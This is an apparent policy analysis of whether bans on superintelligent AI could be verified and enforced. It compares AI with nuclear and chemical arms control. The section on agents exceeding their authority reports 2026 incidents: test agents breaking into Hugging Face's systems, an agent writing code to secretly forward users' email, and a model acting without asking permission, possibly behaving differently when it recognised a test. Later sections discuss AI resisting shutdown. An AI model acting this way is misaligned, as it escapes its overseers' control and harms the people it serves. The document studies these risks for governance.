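| One model can be both useful and dangerous | Harder | Expert judgement |
| A tool can cheaply become an agent | Harder | A few published costs |
| People can copy models | Harder | Measurement |
| Computing thresholds go out of date | Harder | Measurement, with a wide range |
| Demand is very large | Harder | Measured spending |
| The system may itself cross the line | Harder | Tests and incidents for today's agents, conjecture for superintelligence |
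| Few companies can make the chips | Easier | Well-documented facts about the industry |
| Large data centres are visible | Easier | Observation |
| Few developers lead the field | Easier | Observation |
| AI that nobody can control gives its builder no advantage | Easier | Conjecture |

### Telling the banned system from the permitted one

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) uses Vaynman and Volpe's theory to assess how well outsiders can tell military AI from civilian AI. This can be difficult because a model that helps doctors diagnose patients might also help army medics decide whom to treat first. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, rates distinguishability as very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for computing power, and high only for the military hardware that a model operates.

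AI is also highly integrated. One cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). On Vaynman and Volpe's theory, this combination puts AI in the dead zone, where agreement is least likely.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) rates AI as a worse candidate for control than chemical, biological or nuclear technology on all eight dimensions it considers, and calls restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI "structurally impossible". The ratings are qualitative, and they make the older cases look easier than they were. For example, the paper says that industrial chemicals differ from weaponised ones, but the chlorine dropped on Syrian towns was the same gas that waterworks use.

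The tool-only proposals also draw a different line. They would ban superintelligence for armies and companies alike, so inspectors would have to determine how capable a system was, or how much computation went into training it, rather than whether it was military. That would be easier, but still hard. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguished permitted computations from prohibited ones. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a legal one that looked the same. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) say that no test of an AI system is yet conclusive enough for experts to accept it in the same way.

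### Cheap conversion and cheap copies

Further training can change what a model does at a small fraction of the original cost. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that it had spent about $294,000 on computing to turn its general model, V3, into the reasoning model R1. Training V3 had cost more than $5 million. The extra training used about 5% as many chip-hours. If the chips worked at the same rate, it took roughly 1.6 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than MIRI's draft treaty would allow for further training of an existing model. A reasoning model isn't necessarily an agent, but this kind of training helps with long tasks, and connecting a model to other software costs even less.

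A cheap switch turns an ordinary pistol into a working machine gun, but Auto-GPT, which turned a language model into an agent, was limited by that model's abilities. Capping a model's abilities therefore also limits the agents people can make from it. If the model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can also watch for misuse and cut a customer off, which no gun maker can do.

Developers lose this control when they publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. R1's weights, at about 700 gigabytes, fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Hickey notes that such small files are easy to move or steal unnoticed. *The dilemma of dual-use AI*, from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, makes a similar point about software leaking over the internet.

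Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the best of these are not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed by about three months on average. A year earlier it had found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. The real gap may be wider than the latest estimate, because developers can train a model to do well on the standard tests.

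Nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it. But copying spreads only existing abilities, and open-weight developers also need large clusters to train new models, so a cap on training would bind them too. Running a copy also takes chips. The full version of DeepSeek's R1 needs about 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft agreement would let anyone own without declaring them. Someone who stole a much larger model would struggle to run it on so few.

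### How fast a computing threshold decays

Enriching a kilogram of uranium takes as much separative work today as it did in 1970, but the computation needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling because researchers find better training methods. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it had halved about every 8 months (plausible range 5 to 14), a nearly threefold improvement each year. Other published estimates go as high as 16-fold a year.

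If methods improve by a factor of g each year, the time until 10²⁴ operations buy what 10²⁵ buy today is

years = log 10 / log g

If the number of operations a model needs falls by a factor of 3 each year, a tenfold reduction takes about two years and one month. At a factor of 16 a year, it takes ten months. At these rates, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations today, which is Aguirre's cap, would fit under MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ in about two and a half to just over six years.

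Governments raised the limits on computer exports because fast machines had become common. With AI, they would have to keep lowering the cap on training to keep the permitted level of ability from rising. That would be harder politically because each reduction would outlaw projects that were legal the year before.

These rates come from past trends that may not continue, and they may overstate what a small hidden cluster could do. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured progress came from methods whose advantage grows with scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly. But Daley points out that reasoning models can gain new abilities without a new training run by using more computation while they run, which a training threshold doesn't count.

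### Demand

Weak demand seemed to explain the best compliance records among the earlier bans, so the strong demand for AI is probably the most worrying difference. There is no civilian market for anthrax weapons, and the best-funded start-up in embryo editing has raised about $30 million. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $200 billion on capital investments in 2024, much of it on data centres for AI. Research that Hickey cites suggests software built on general-purpose models could help with around half the tasks in the economy.

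Supporters of a ban reply that customers mostly want results, and that tools could supply most of those results. Nobody has measured how much of the market would remain under a tool-only rule. But some customers want autonomy itself. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI meant the model to handle more complex tasks with less human help.

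Demand can also fall if agents prove unreliable. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that all major American banks use AI agents, but that since the incidents of summer 2026, several have limited how long their agents can work and which systems the agents can reach. One source said the incidents had discouraged banks from adopting the latest models.

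### Agents that exceed their authority

Chlorine stays in its cylinder unless somebody releases it or the cylinder fails, but in 2026 AI agents repeatedly did things their developers had not authorised. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called this an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test. In November, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written code to secretly send copies of outgoing email to an outsider, although the agent never ran the code.

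OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, a few weeks before its planned release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that customers want an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle, but that this model sometimes kept going when it should have asked for permission.

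The decision was voluntary and kept only one version off the market. By November OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it is the company's first public model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI development. If such models make research faster, computing thresholds will go out of date sooner.

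It is hard to measure how often AI agents exceed their authority. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In simulations by Britain's AI Security Institute, however, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute tested the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and some of the behaviour may have depended on the model recognising a simulation. Both results could be right because the tests used different tasks, but a law that relied on a single obedience score would depend heavily on who wrote the test.

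Tests can also miss violations. In *ScopeBench* (2026), an automatic check of results missed 331 of the 558 runs in which agents broke the rules. In most of those runs, the agent had tried something forbidden and gained nothing from it. Complaints are rougher evidence. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user reports, found that 498 of them (7.5%) described an agent exceeding the intended scope of its task. This percentage is not a failure rate, because people rarely post about an agent that did what they asked.

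A UN scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks the Hugging Face attack was already a significant case of this. But people stopped those agents, and the claim that nobody could stop a superintelligence is still conjecture.

The closest precedent is probably research on dangerous viruses, which can also produce something unintended that then spreads by itself. A rule that bans or permits work according to its purpose helps little in either case, because the people in charge may have had a lawful purpose. The incidents do fit Aguirre's proposal fairly well, since they involved systems that could already act on other computers, and he would regulate autonomy more strictly than knowledge.

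### What makes AI easier to control

The most advanced AI chips have far fewer sources than anthrax bacteria, which live in soil, or uranium ore, which many countries have. Besides ASML, the suppliers include TSMC in Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, and the three companies that make nearly all the fast memory the chips need. AI chips also fail or become outdated within several years, whereas highly enriched uranium stays usable indefinitely. A country that lost its supply of chips would therefore find it harder and harder to keep up.

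Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, notes that AI chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Nuclear inspectors also never had to deal with anything like a published model, which contains the results of its training computation and needs far fewer chips to run than to train.

Large data centres are hard to hide. With cooling and other equipment, 100,000 H100s draw about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes, and the buildings and power lines are visible in satellite images. But 16 H100s draw only about 22 kilowatts, less than many fast chargers for electric cars, so small clusters can't be found this way. Training a leading model takes weeks or months, much longer than growing bacteria for a weapon, so inspectors could find evidence of the training before the model is finished.

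AI chips might also keep trustworthy records of their own use. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* discusses controls built into chips that could check compliance with an agreement and perhaps block a forbidden computation. Uranium centrifuges have no equivalent controls. The chip controls are mostly proposals so far, and nobody has shown that they could withstand tampering by a government with full access to the chips.

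Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, nearly all of them in the United States and China, whereas the chemical weapons inspectors in The Hague have to monitor thousands of plants in many countries. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could therefore cover most of the field, but either government could wreck it by leaving, as the United States did with the Iran nuclear deal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the chemical and nuclear treaties as the strongest precedents for a binding system with inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also treats computing power as a promising target for verification.

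### Would anyone gain by cheating?

A government that secretly builds a nuclear weapon controls that weapon. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that superintelligent AI, unlike a bomb, could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. He therefore thinks no state has an interest in anyone building it. An essay by Aguirre, promoted by Keep the Future Human, similarly argues that such agents "would absorb power, not grant it".

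If they are right, a ban on superintelligence would have an advantage over nearly every earlier arms agreement, because cheating wouldn't pay. But what matters is whether a developer believes this. Suppose a developer thinks it has a probability p of controlling the system, would gain G if it succeeded and would lose L if it failed. It expects to benefit from going ahead if

p > L / (G + L)

If the loss from failure is ten times the gain from success, the chance of success has to exceed 91% for going ahead to be worthwhile. Most developers might be less confident than that, but one that put its chances at 95% would still go ahead. Whether anyone goes ahead therefore depends on the most optimistic developer, whose estimate may also be the most mistaken.

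An AI slightly weaker than an uncontrollable one could be extremely valuable, so even cautious governments have a reason to get as close to that threshold as they dare. Nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be for control to fail. Daley adds that a large enough lead in AI might give a country a lasting advantage, and that country would then have little reason to accept monitoring.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

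Daley argues that better monitoring technology, which usually helps arms control, could also leave less room for agreement on AI. His example is a deal that requires the United States and China to declare every training run above a set amount of computation and let the other side monitor it. This is more modest than a cap because it offers warning but leaves both countries free to continue.

To check a training run, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same information reveals how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and how its best laboratories work. AI makes the problem worse, because software that can detect a hidden training run can also combine data on power use, chip failures and job advertisements to infer a company's plans. The monitors could also store the data and learn more from it years later.

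A government that fears spying will share less, which leaves the other side less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the deal at home can then call it unverifiable and demand more access, which makes the fear of spying worse. Something like this happened with nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific finding. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to verify from outside.

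Daley's argument extends Coe and Vaynman's work on the dangers of being inspected. Better software makes inspections more likely to catch a cheat, but it also increases the damage they can do to the inspected party. Whether agreement becomes easier depends on which effect grows faster. Nobody has measured this for AI, so Daley's conclusion remains a conjecture.

Daley's main remedy is to design monitoring that reveals only whether the inspected side is complying, and to let that side check what was collected. American negotiators managed something similar with their missile sensor in 1987, but it had to measure only a simple physical property. For AI, researchers have tested ways of limiting leaks in six narrow verification tasks, which doesn't come close to showing that a whole system would be secure against a hostile government. Daley also wants joint technical tests to start before governments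 settle their positions. The scientists who did this for nuclear testing took two decades, and he thinks that would be too slow for AI.

### Critics of the analogy and of the ban

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many express doubt that an "IAEA for AI" would work, because software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, private companies lead the field, and the technology changes faster than institutions do. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the destructive power of nuclear weapons was clear after Hiroshima.

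Hatz nevertheless finds the comparison useful, partly as a source of warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance and rejected it. A cap on AI training could meet the same objection, because it would leave today's leaders with the best existing models. Hatz's favourable verdict is not very surprising, because she included only works that set out to learn something from nuclear history. Her 43 works were therefore unlikely to include any by writers who thought the exercise pointless.

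Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Hoover Institution, doubts that a ban would work even for autonomous weapons. She calls AI weapons "too diffuse to ban outright", since governments can't agree on a definition and algorithms leave few physical traces. She also says that bans usually collapse when a technology becomes central to military power. She doesn't count cases, but the earlier bans are broadly consistent with her claim, since armies gave up poison gas only after it had become less useful to them. A ban on superintelligence would at least come before any army depended on superintelligence.

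Other critics reject the premise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. They think restricting advanced AI to a few approved organisations would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. After the 2026 incidents, the banks mostly tightened passwords and permissions, which is the sort of ordinary safety work Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

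If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that superintelligence isn't coming, banning it would itself sacrifice little, but the limits on chips, training and research needed to enforce the ban would still hold back a great deal of other AI work. The bans on human cloning never raised this problem, because governments could enforce them without restricting the rest of biology.
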